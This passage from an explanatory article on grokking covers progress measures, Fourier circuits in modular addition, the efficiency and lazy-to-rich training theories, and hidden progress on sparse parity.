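A network with five equally strong frequencies out of 56 would have a density of 0.09. The Fourier coefficient ratio compares cosines with sines:

$$\mathrm{FCR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\!\left(\frac{\|\mu_k\|}{\|\nu_k\|},\frac{\|\nu_k\|}{\|\mu_k\|}\right)$$

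It is 1 if the two are equally strong at every frequency, and close to 0 if one of them dominates everywhere.

The measure that changes depends on the operation. In the embedding, the density falls for addition and subtraction while the ratio stays high. The ratio falls for multiplication while the density stays at 1. Both fall for $ab + b$, which combines addition with multiplication. The density never changed for $a^2 + ab + b^2$, which the network failed to learn from 30% of the table.

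The result for multiplication may depend on the coordinates the measure uses. Modulo a prime, multiplying nonzero numbers is equivalent to adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the first four powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their exponents, 1 and 2, and get the third power, which is 3. A network could therefore multiply by turning exponents into angles. A wave along the exponents is equally strong at every ordinary frequency, so a measure that looks for a few strong ordinary frequencies would miss it.

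Furuta and colleagues call both the density and the ratio progress measures, but they report that the relevant curve bends at almost the same point where accuracy levels off. A progress measure should change before the behavior does. On this evidence, the two quantities are better for identifying what kind of solution a network has reached than for detecting that one is developing.

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a collection of checkpoints posted online, includes a re-run of the example set-up, saved every 100 epochs, which makes it possible to follow single frequencies. The network's training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, and its test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. It ended with four key frequencies. For each one, 575-lab measured how much of the embedding's variance it accounted for and how clean its circle was. Cleanness is the fraction of the signal in the circle's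 plane that oscillates at that frequency, and its baseline is about 50%.

| Frequency | Share of variance at epoch 1,000 | Share at epoch 10,017 | Share at the end | Circle over 90% clean at epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

One circle was clean less than halfway to the jump, and its share of the variance had been growing steadily since about epoch 100. The other three became clean much closer to the jump, the last one just after it. The four frequencies together accounted for 12% of the variance at epoch 1,000, 54% when test accuracy passed 90%, and 92% at the end, so nearly half of the increase came after most test answers were already right. These figures describe the embedding, which tends to become organized later than the output, so the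 logits may have been further along. 575-lab did not compute restricted or excluded loss, but the run fits the pattern in the original curves, with real growth during the plateau and a good deal more during and after the jump.

### Other seeds, sizes and amounts of data

Nanda and colleagues found the same three phases, in the same order, in four more networks that differed only in the random seed. All five runs finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The starting weights therefore seem to have little effect on how long memorizing takes but a considerable effect on when the circuit replaces it.

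Two-layer transformers also grok to some degree, but the optimizer anomaly that Thilak and colleagues described disturbs their loss curves. For one such network, Nanda and colleagues show that excluded loss changes fairly smoothly before the jump.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" also reports training and test losses for other amounts of data and other moduli, and analyzes the finished networks. It doesn't plot restricted or excluded loss over training for these runs, so we can see when grokking occurs but not whether hidden progress comes first. With modulus 113, networks trained on 10 or 20% of the pairs did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, faster with more data, and those trained on 60% or more generalized immediately.

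Modulus 109 behaved like 113. With modulus 53, the networks never generalized at the usual weight decay of 1 but grokked at 5. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorizing so few pairs (about 840) takes such small weights that only strong weight decay favors the general solution. With modulus 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs, and the networks generalized immediately at every weight decay from 0.3 to 8. When the researchers reduced the training set, networks trained on 5 or 10% of the pairs memorized them and never generalized, while those trained on 20% again generalized immediately. The researchers found no setting in between where generalization was delayed.

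The run without weight decay is the most informative check, because if excluded loss had risen there, it could not have been tracking anything that leads to generalization. The network memorized its examples, but excluded loss did not rise and no grokking followed, which suggests that the circuit never began to form. The paper doesn't define the "full excluded loss" that it plots for this run. A network without a circuit has no key frequencies to read from its final weights, so the filter presumably removes every frequency of the sum.

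Removing weight decay is also a blunt intervention, because it changes the whole course of training. It shows that the circuit and the jump depend on a common cause. Showing that the circuit's growth determines when the jump happens would require speeding up or slowing down that growth alone.

Of the other restraints on the network, dropout led to grokking in all three seeds at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, never did at any of three strengths. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout both lead a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Fourier circuit requires, while an L1 penalty concentrates it in a few. The sparsity measure fails for the dropout networks. They generalized, but their embeddings ended with Gini coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26, while most of the networks with weight decay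 ended between 0.55 and 0.8.

The paper's text also says that less weight decay makes grokking slower, but the times it gives show the opposite: about 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3. The first and last times were probably swapped, since the caption of the relevant figure agrees with the text, but the times are not safe to use.

### Frequencies chosen in hindsight

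To calculate either loss at epoch 3,000, a researcher needs the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that progress measures are typically derived from a completed mechanism and then applied to earlier checkpoints. They add that nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behavior is retrospective, and that early-warning signals need tests in which researchers predict the outcome before seeing it. Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no general way to tell in advance when a jump will come.

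A curve that follows only the winning frequencies can also make the history look tidier than it was, because it leaves out those of the 56 candidates that grew for a while and then disappeared. In the run from 575-lab, frequency 6 rose to 2.8% of the embedding's variance by epoch 9,000 but fell to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. Frequency 25 briefly reached 7% at epoch 12,000, then shrank again. An earlier run with the same settings, seed and training set ended with five frequencies, including frequency 6. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding errors that vary between sessions on the same kind of hardware. So in practice, even the starting weights don't determine which frequencies win.

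Nanda and colleagues answer part of this objection in a footnote. Instead of removing the known key frequencies, a researcher can remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn, compute excluded loss each time, and take the highest value. This maximum will rise if the network relies heavily on any frequency, so the researcher doesn't need to know which one in advance. They say that the curves look broadly similar but leave out the plots. The footnote doesn't cover restricted loss. The method also assumes that the solution consists of frequencies, which they learned by analyzing a trained network. Someone studying a new task with an unknown algorithm would not know what to remove.

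The objection is serious for forecasting, but it is weaker against the claim that the circuit was growing before the jump. Choosing the frequencies afterwards can't make restricted loss fall before those frequencies help predict the answer. If the circuit had appeared all at once at epoch 9,400, neither loss would have shown anything unusual before then, whichever frequencies the researchers had picked.

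### Later tests of the ordering

Work from 2026 supports the ordering for modular addition, although it uses different measures. It also describes a task where restricted loss gives almost no advance warning of the jump in test accuracy.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measure the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in a network's hidden activity that depends only on the sum $a+b$. It includes every frequency, so they don't have to choose particular ones. They also take the hidden activity at a given moment, fit a new output layer to it using only the training pairs, and test that layer on the held-out pairs without installing it in the network. If the new layer does well, the hidden layer already contains what generalization requires, and only the network's own output layer has yet to learn to use it.

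They ran this test on 20 networks with one hidden layer and a modulus of 31. Before starting the runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000, so they could not pick a flattering stretch afterwards. In every run, training accuracy stayed at 100% during this stretch and training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The refitted output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, which is a substantial rise because even an ideal solution can fall well short of 1. The theoretical value is 0.4 for a similar network that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU.

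Besides differing in size from the example run, these networks use an optimizer that takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is. The weights therefore keep moving even when the loss is flat, and the training loss levels off well above zero. Because of these differences, the result is independent support for hidden progress rather than a replication. Using a refit that keeps only Fourier components, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan report a comparable result in every run of a one-layer transformer with moduli of 89 and 113, although the training loss rose in those runs. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that measures assuming nothing about the task or the finished circuit also reveal hidden progress in modular addition.

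The exception comes from *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026). They trained networks to decide whether two numbers below 48 are both even or both odd. Of 1,000 runs, 105 had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a sharp and lasting rise, and they studied 30 of these. Restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, or at most 1% of the plateau.

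Lin and Wang also raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs at different points on the plateau and recorded when the network eventually generalized. Early on, the effects followed no consistent order. In one run, from about epoch 5,000 onwards, larger increases reliably made generalization come earlier and larger decreases delayed it. Test accuracy was still at chance then, thousands of epochs before its rise, so training had changed in a way that affected the timing of the jump before restricted loss moved.

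## Why test accuracy jumps while the circuit grows steadily

In the example run, the Fourier circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs before test accuracy began to rise, partly because the circuit can't change an answer until its contribution to the right logit outweighs what the rest of the network adds to the wrong ones.

### A growing signal among noise

On a pair outside the training set, the circuit raises the logit of the right answer. The memorizing component also affects the logits, but its contribution is close to noise because what it stored about the training pairs has little to do with this one.

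In a toy model of this, the circuit adds a signal $s$ to the right answer, and the memorizing component adds a random number to each of the 112 wrong answers. The random numbers are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network answers correctly if all 112 are below $s$. Each one is below $s$ with probability $\Phi(s)$, the cumulative normal distribution, so

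$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(s)^{112}$$

The same logits also give an average test loss:

| Signal $s$ | Test accuracy | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 5.22 |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 4.23 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.25 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 2.78 |
| 3 | 86% | 2.32 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 1.88 |

If the signal grew at a constant rate from 0 to 5 over 10,000 epochs, accuracy would still be under 0.1% at epoch 3,000. It would reach 8% at epoch 4,000 and 86% at epoch 6,000, so a fifth of the growth would produce more than three quarters of the rise. Accuracy rises this steeply because the right answer has to outscore all 112 wrong answers at once. At epoch 4,000, when the signal is 2, the right answer would outscore any given wrong answer 98% of the time but all of them only 8% of the time.

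Accuracy depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. If the signal stayed at 2 and the noise shrank by a third, accuracy would again go from 8% to 86%. Accuracy could therefore jump during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorizing component, even if the circuit had stopped improving.

The toy model adds no noise to the right answer, which is why accuracy starts near zero rather than at the 0.9% expected from random guessing. With equal noise on all 113 answers, accuracy rises more gradually, reaching about 31% at a signal of 2, 66% at 3 and 91% at 4. The model also gives every pair the same signal. Some pairs are probably harder than others, and that variation would flatten the curve further. It also omits two effects. A half-formed Fourier circuit raises the logits of some wrong answers along with the right one, and memorized answers sometimes help on new pairs, because a network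 that has stored 3 + 8 may give the same answer for 8 + 3.

Real networks are also sensitive to this balance, as Varma, Shah and colleagues found in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with nearly the same settings as the example run, and split the logits into two parts. The first part contains everything that varies as $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ at any of the 56 frequencies, so they didn't need to know the key frequencies. They attributed the rest to the memorizing component.

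In a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By about step 1,500, the circuit was contributing more to the right answer's logit than the memorizing component was. But test loss didn't begin to fall until step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. Such a gap is expected, because the circuit can contribute more to the right answer than the memorizing component does and still be outweighed by the noise that the memorizing component adds to wrong answers. After step 4,000, the memorizing component contributed almost nothing to the right answer's logit and the circuit's own contribution was falling, yet test loss continued to improve. Varma and colleagues infer that training was still removing memorized scores for wrong answers.

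The split is approximate. On training examples, both components raise the right answer's score, so the filter counts some of the memorizing component's contribution as the circuit's. The true crossing may therefore have come after step 1,500.

### Why weight decay removes the memorized solution

The threshold explains why a shift in the balance makes accuracy jump, but not why the balance shifts when the network already gets every training example right. Varma and colleagues attribute the shift to efficiency, which is the size of the logits a component produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

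After a network has fitted its training set, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, because scaling up all the logits makes the correct answers more confident and lowers the loss. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights. Suppose the Fourier circuit needs a weight norm of 1 to produce certain logits on the training examples, and the memorizing component needs a norm of 2 to produce the same logits. Having the circuit produce a larger share of the logits then makes the weights smaller without changing the training loss. Training can therefore keep moving the weights in a consistent direction while the training loss is flat. In the example run, the sum of squared weights did fall throughout circuit formation.

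How far the shift goes depends on how logits scale with weights. Suppose that multiplying all of a component's weights by $c$ multiplies its logits by $c^\kappa$. In a simple ReLU network, $\kappa$ is the number of layers. Varma and colleagues consider components that produce identical logits on the training examples and let $P_i$ be the norm that component $i$ needs for a standard set of logits. For ordinary weight decay, they prove that the best solution gives everything to the most efficient component if $\kappa \geq 2$. If $\kappa < 2$, every component keeps a share proportional to

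$$P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The general solution ends up eight times as strong as the memorized one when the norms are 1 and 2 and $\kappa = 1.2$, the values used in the paper's simulation. The theorem describes where training should end but doesn't predict how long it takes to get there.

The simulation by Varma and colleagues contains two lookup tables, a general one that is right everywhere and one that is right on the training examples but gives high probability to wrong answers elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each table. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was made less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell without a delay. These results show that a general solution that is more efficient but slower to learn is enough to produce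 grokking, but they don't show that real networks grok for this reason.

Efficiency can also explain why the memorizing component disappears faster near the end. The gradient that supports it is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. If the right answer's logit exceeds each of the other 112 by 5, this probability is 43%. At a lead of 8 it is 3.6%, and at 10 only 0.5%. As the more efficient circuit takes over, the network can sustain a larger lead, and the gradient that had kept the memorized weights from decaying shrinks. A contribution that passes through two layers of such weights then decays twice as fast as the weights, because the logits depend on their product. The squared weights did fall more steeply during cleanup, which fits this account, but Nanda and colleagues did not measure the gradient on the memorizing component separately.

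Rounding can remove part of the push. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer leads all the others by 22 or more, its computed probability is exactly 1, and the loss and the push on its logit are exactly 0. Only tiny pushes on the wrong answers remain. Weight decay would keep shrinking the weights until the lead was small enough for the loss to rise above 0 again. In a run without weight decay, there might be almost nothing left to move the network, so rounding could in principle lengthen a plateau.

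### Partial and reversed grokking

In the efficiency account, the size of the training set matters because a memorizing component has to store every new example, and so needs larger weights as the set grows. The Fourier circuit already handles the new examples without any change. Memorization should therefore be more efficient below some critical training-set size, and the circuit more efficient above it.

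To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized. They trained others on large parts of the real table and kept those in which the Fourier part made up more than 95% of the logits' size. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while the others did not. Efficiency varied a great deal between random seeds, though, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the circuit.

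If efficiency decides the outcome, removing training data should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they generalized, then continued training on a small subset of the same pairs. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but when the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. Changing the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on this threshold size, as they had predicted, because weight decay scales the penalty on both solutions equally. They also found ungrokking in many of nine other tasks.

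The result is also relevant to Millidge's puzzle about why networks that have learned to generalize rarely stop. On this account, they keep generalizing only as long as memorizing the training set is less efficient.

Near the critical size, neither solution has much of an advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture and partial accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12 to 16% of the table, and at least six ended that way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. In a run they selected for closer study, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then went to 100%. They suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the circuit. Nanda and colleagues had seen no generalization from 10 or 20% of the table after 40,000 epochs, but given how long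 this run took, they may have stopped too early.

Ungrokking is better evidence for the theory than semi-grokking, because the theory required a collapse but was compatible with either a mixture or a single winner near the critical size. If $\kappa$ is the number of layers, a one-layer transformer should fall under the winner-takes-all case, because its embedding, attention, MLP and output matrix act in sequence. The mixtures suggest that the theorem doesn't carry over to transformers so simply.

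The critical size is not fixed either. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalized kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. The solution a network ends up with therefore depends partly on its starting weights, not only on which solution is more efficient.

The main gap in the theory is that it doesn't explain grokking without weight decay, which Power and colleagues saw in their division run. Varma and colleagues admit that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent also favors efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does, and that the two effects add together.

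### When the network's features change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to the speed at which a network changes its features, the quantities that its inner layers compute. A large network can fit its training examples with small adjustments to its weights that leave these features almost as they were at the random start. If $w_0$ are the starting weights, its output is then close to

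$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

which is linear in the weights. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the features themselves change. If the random features suit the task badly, a lazy fit works on the training examples and fails on new ones, and the network generalizes only after it has learned better features.

Kumar and colleagues control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a factor $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the features barely have to move and training stays lazy for longer. Larger initial weights also make training lazier, and Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why Liu, Michaud and Tegmark could induce grokking by enlarging them.

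In their simplest example, which doesn't involve modular arithmetic, a network has to learn $y = \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta \cdot x)^2$, the square of one particular combination of its inputs, but its starting features mostly represent linear functions. Trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, it first fit a linear function, which raised the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its features began to align with $\beta$ and the test loss fell. With 50 training examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalized without a delay.

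Kumar and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23, again without weight decay. It grokked while its parameter norm grew. They regard this as a counterexample to the efficiency account, in which the general solution needs smaller weights. The result shows that networks can grok without their weights shrinking. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because efficiency is a comparison of two solutions at the same loss, and the training loss in this run kept falling long after training accuracy was perfect. The delay was also short, with perfect training accuracy at about epoch 2,000 and generalization at about 3,000 to 4,000.

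Their experiment on the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues is more relevant to the example run. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.15 eliminated grokking, and increasing it lengthened the delay. Weight decay had the opposite effect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay forces the features to change because it shrinks all weights regardless of what they do. Boursier and colleagues likewise say that weight decay can trigger the transition from lazy to rich training or make it happen sooner.

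But the transformer did not stay lazy for long. Kumar and colleagues compared it with its linear approximation and found that the two diverged early in training, even though the transformer still grokked. They conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. Changing $\alpha$ also alters how strongly the loss drives the weight updates, so being able to control the delay with $\alpha$ doesn't prove that training was lazy during the plateau.

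*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, a 2025 position paper, treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization, which an experimenter can avoid by starting with smaller weights or larger targets. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), however, describes the causal relationship between the weight norm and delayed generalization as still unclear.

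The two theories overlap more than this dispute suggests. In both, the network quickly learns a fit that fails on new examples, and a slower process then replaces it. The efficiency account explains why the replacement happens under weight decay, while the lazy-to-rich account explains why learning the general solution can take so long, even without weight decay.

### Features that improve before the output layer can use them

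If training were strictly lazy during the plateau, the features would not improve until test accuracy moved. *Two Speeds of Learning* tests this by dividing a network into an encoder, which turns the input into features, and a readout, the final layer, which turns features into logits. It trains transformers and simpler networks without attention on three tasks, using three random seeds for each combination of task and architecture. The tasks are addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on three unknown positions in a string of 40.

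They judged the encoder by its critical dimension. To find it, they grouped the feature vectors by correct answer and projected them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means the features distinguish the answers more robustly.

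The critical dimension began to fall during the plateau, before test accuracy started to rise. Depending on the task and the type of network, roughly 20 to 80% of its total fall on training examples, and 5 to 50% on test examples, happened in this period. This rules out a strictly lazy plateau in these networks. But at least half of the fall on test examples, and nearly all of it in the most extreme case, came later, so the features did not mature smoothly during the plateau in every network.

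The researchers measured how well the features would steer the readout's updates toward the correct answers, separately for training and test examples. The advantage for training examples was typically largest after the network reached perfect training accuracy but before it began to generalize, and then shrank. It was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok. On this account, the readout learns to exploit the training examples before the features are good enough to support a general rule. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refitted output layers also support this account, because they generalized long before the networks' own. Neither result shows that the readout's bias toward training examples causes the delay, since the bias could be another sign that the network is still memorizing.

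*Two Speeds of Learning* also challenges a well-known example of grokking outside arithmetic. To make a network grok on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had enlarged the initial weights more than fourfold and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a much older method reaches nearly 98% on the task. Its features got worse during the plateau, as the critical dimension rose and a new readout fitted to the features became less accurate. With normal initial weights and the full training set, the delay vanished. So not every curve that looks like grokking involves hidden improvement in the features.

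### How much of the jump comes from the metric

If accuracy has a threshold, the suddenness might come entirely from the choice to measure accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite a general argument of this kind from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who studied apparently emergent abilities of large language models. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that measures with a hard threshold are misleading and that researchers should look at continuous ones such as loss.

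Kumar and colleagues found a case where the jump comes entirely from how accuracy is scored. They trained a student network to reproduce the numerical outputs of a teacher network, and counted an answer as correct if it fell within a chosen distance of the teacher's. In the same run, the accuracy curve shows grokking for some distances but not for others. Training and test loss stay close together throughout, so the losses show no delay in generalization.

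Modular addition has a less arbitrary definition of a correct answer, but the threshold still explains much of the steep rise in test accuracy. It can't explain the test loss, which is continuous and also drops abruptly. In the toy model, the loss falls by 0.99 as the signal grows from 0 to 1, by 0.98 from 1 to 2 and by 0.93 from 2 to 3. If the circuit grew steadily against constant noise, test loss would decline steadily throughout the plateau. But test loss stayed flat for thousands of epochs in the example run, and it rose in Power and colleagues' division run.

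A gradual handover from memorizing to generalizing would not keep it flat either. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, the memorizing component puts all its weight on one wrong answer for each test example. Let $w_G$ and $w_M$ be the strengths of the general and memorized solutions. Leaving out the weight penalty, the test loss for 113 possible answers is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{w_G}}{111 + e^{w_G} + e^{w_M}}$$

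If we hold $w_G + w_M$ at 10, as in the invented example for excluded loss, the training loss stays constant because it depends only on this sum. As $w_G$ rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and 8, the test loss falls from 10.0 to 6.0, 2.3, 0.34 and 0.04. Accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% when $w_G$ passes 5, even though the test loss would fall throughout.

A logarithmic axis can make even this decline look sudden, because the first step cuts the loss by 40% and the last by nearly 90%. Some of the apparent flatness of a test-loss curve may therefore come from the axis. But the axis can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't turn a falling curve into a rising one. Test loss on the squared-function task rose before it fell, even though that task has no threshold for a correct answer.

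Test loss can stay flat while the circuit grows only if the memorized noise also grows or the circuit does much of its growing late. Both seem to happen. In the run that Varma and colleagues followed, the circuit and the memorizing component both strengthened between steps 200 and 1,500, even as the total weight norm fell. In the example run, restricted loss, which filters out nearly all of the memorized noise, fell slowly at first and then faster as grokking began. Some of the suddenness therefore comes from the circuit's own growth.

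## Why growth is slow at first and then fast

In the example run, restricted loss fell slowly for thousands of epochs and then faster as grokking began, so the Fourier circuit's growth seems to have accelerated. The reason is hard to find in modular addition because the memorizing component is changing at the same time. Barak and colleagues studied a simpler task, sparse parity, on which networks make hidden progress without memorizing anything. They proved how that progress unfolds for one idealized network.

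### A task without partial credit

Each input is a string of $n$ bits, each written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of $k$ relevant bits, so it is −1 if an odd number of them are −1, and +1 otherwise. Nothing in the input marks which bits are relevant. With 50 bits and three relevant ones, the relevant bits could be any of 19,600 triples.

A partly right guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. Suppose the relevant bits are 4, 17 and 31, and someone guesses 4, 17 and 20. The guess gives the right label only when bits 20 and 31 agree, which happens half the time. A guess with no correct positions is also right half the time. All 19,599 wrong triples have the same accuracy, so a search can't reach the right one through small improvements in accuracy.

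The difficulty is computational, not a lack of information. Identifying one triple among 19,600 takes a little over 14 bits, so a few dozen labelled examples would normally be enough for someone who could check every triple against them. Gradient descent instead learns from noisy averages over examples, and any method that does so needs either a number of averages or a precision in each that grows roughly as $n^k$.

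Barak and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary training works on small cases. They tried 15 kinds of network, from single neurons to networks with 1,000 neurons, on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every case in at least 5 of 25 trials. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

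Every batch in these runs contained new random examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize. The flat stretch therefore can't come from a memorizing component that hides a finished circuit. When Barak and colleagues reused a limited set of examples and added weight decay, some networks fitted those examples first and generalized much later, as in grokking.

Nanda and colleagues saw something similar on other tasks. They trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random pairs at every step. Training and test loss fell together, but the loss on each of the six digits of the answer had its own sudden drop. When they used only 700 training examples, the model grokked.

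### The faint signal in the first gradient

Gradient descent can get started even though a wrong guess at the set of bits reveals nothing, because an untrained network's output depends a little on many sets at once. The gradient can pick up the tiny part that involves the right set.

The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. It is active when the sum of the bits is positive. Barak and colleagues use a loss that rewards agreement between the neuron's output and the label $y$. The average push on the weight of bit $i$ is then

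$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbb{1}\!\left(\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0\right)\right]$$

Suppose that only bits 1 and 2 are relevant, so $y = x_1 x_2$. For bit 1, $y\,x_1 = x_2$, because $x_1^2 = 1$. When the sum of all bits is positive, $x_2$ is more often +1 than −1, so the average push on bit 1's weight is clearly positive. For an irrelevant bit such as bit 5, $y\,x_5 = x_1 x_2 x_5$. A positive sum shifts the average of this three-bit product much less than it shifts the average of a single bit, so the average push on bit 5's weight is closer to zero.

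In general, multiplying the label by a relevant bit leaves a product of $k-1$ bits, and multiplying it by an irrelevant one gives a product of $k+1$. Let $\hat f(S)$ be the average of $f(x)$ times the product of the bits in the set $S$. Barak and colleagues say that a function $f$ has a Fourier gap of $\gamma$ at the relevant set $S$ if

$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ that leaves out one relevant bit and every set $S^+$ that adds an irrelevant one. If the neuron's on-off pattern has such a gap, and the estimate of the gradient is accurate to within $\gamma/2$, the $k$ largest entries of the gradient are exactly the relevant bits.

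The signal in the gradient is very weak. With 51 bits, four of them relevant, the paper's formulas give an average push of about 0.00115 on a relevant weight and 0.00007 on an irrelevant one, a ratio of about 16. But a single example pushes a weight by −1, 0 or 1, so even after averaging over 400,000 examples, the noise in each weight's average is still about as large as the difference between relevant and irrelevant weights. Reducing the noise to a fifth of that difference takes around 10 million examples. There are only about 250,000 possible sets of four bits, so the gradient offers no shortcut around the difficulty of the problem. But it does point in the right direction from the first step, and small steps can accumulate the evidence.

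Barak and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels support this explanation. They flipped up to 49% of the labels at random. At 49%, the average gradient shrinks to 2% of its normal size but keeps the same direction. Networks with 100 neurons still learned a 50-bit task with three relevant bits, although training took much longer.

The proof for ordinary networks is narrower than the experiments. It covers only an even number of relevant bits, a particular random start with weights of ±1, and batches whose size grows roughly as $n^k$. With batches that large, the first step alone is enough to identify the relevant bits, so the theorem doesn't explain a long flat stretch. For other starting weights, Barak and colleagues calculated the gap numerically on short strings and found that it was often of a similar size. The gap also tended to grow during training in single neurons with a sine activation,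 which their theory doesn't explain.

### Evidence against random search

A network could also solve sparse parity through a random search that eventually finds the right bits, much as Millidge proposed for grokking. Barak and colleagues tested this without looking inside the network.

Barak and colleagues measured how long training took in a million random trials. Some runs took far longer than the median, but none succeeded near the start. A random search has the same chance of success at every step, so about 6.7% of its runs, or 67,000 in a million, should finish within a tenth of the median time.

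This rules out guessing with no memory, but not a slow random walk, which would also produce few very early successes because it needs time to get anywhere. In another experiment, Barak and colleagues trained several networks from the same starting weights on different random examples. Their loss curves and finishing times were similar, while networks with different starting weights varied much more. If noise from the batches had carried the weights to the solution, changing the examples should have made a large difference.

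Extra width also helped less than it would in a random search. If each neuron searched separately, a thousand times as many neurons should find the answer about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million neurons on tasks with 30, 40 and 50 bits, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Beyond a certain width, training hardly sped up, and the main benefit of more neurons was that fewer runs took exceptionally long.

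The number of training steps is weaker evidence. On small tasks, it grew roughly as $n$ to the power of a small multiple of $k$. A blind search through all weight settings should take exponentially many steps in $n$, so this slower growth counts against a blind search. But trying every set of $k$ bits also takes about $n^k$ steps. That search requires $k$ to be given in advance. Some designs had $k$ built in, but the standard ReLU networks did not, and their training times still depended on $k$. The exponent also increased for larger $n$, which would not happen in an exhaustive search.

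To follow the progress inside the network, Barak and colleagues used a weight-movement measure, the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value:

$$\rho = \max_i |w_i(t) - w_i(0)|$$

The explanation relies on the difference between drift and noise. For example, if a relevant weight drifts by 0.001 per step in one direction and noise moves it by about 0.05 per step in random directions, then after 100 steps the drift totals 0.1, but noise has typically moved the weight by 0.5. Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise grows only with the square root, so the two are equal at 2,500 steps. By 10,000 steps, the drift is 10 and the noise is typically only 5.

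In the experiments, the rise in $\rho$ was clearly different from the largest of many unbiased random walks, even while loss and accuracy showed no progress. $\rho$ also separated networks learning the task from networks training on pure noise. Plots of individual weights show that the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure more loosely than Nanda and colleagues do. They include any function of the training state that helps predict the remaining time, so in an exhaustive search, the number of candidates already checked would qualify. A rising $\rho$ is therefore evidence against a search with no memory, but it doesn't by itself establish what makes the network succeed. The idealized case is more useful for that.

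### How a weight can spend most of its time small

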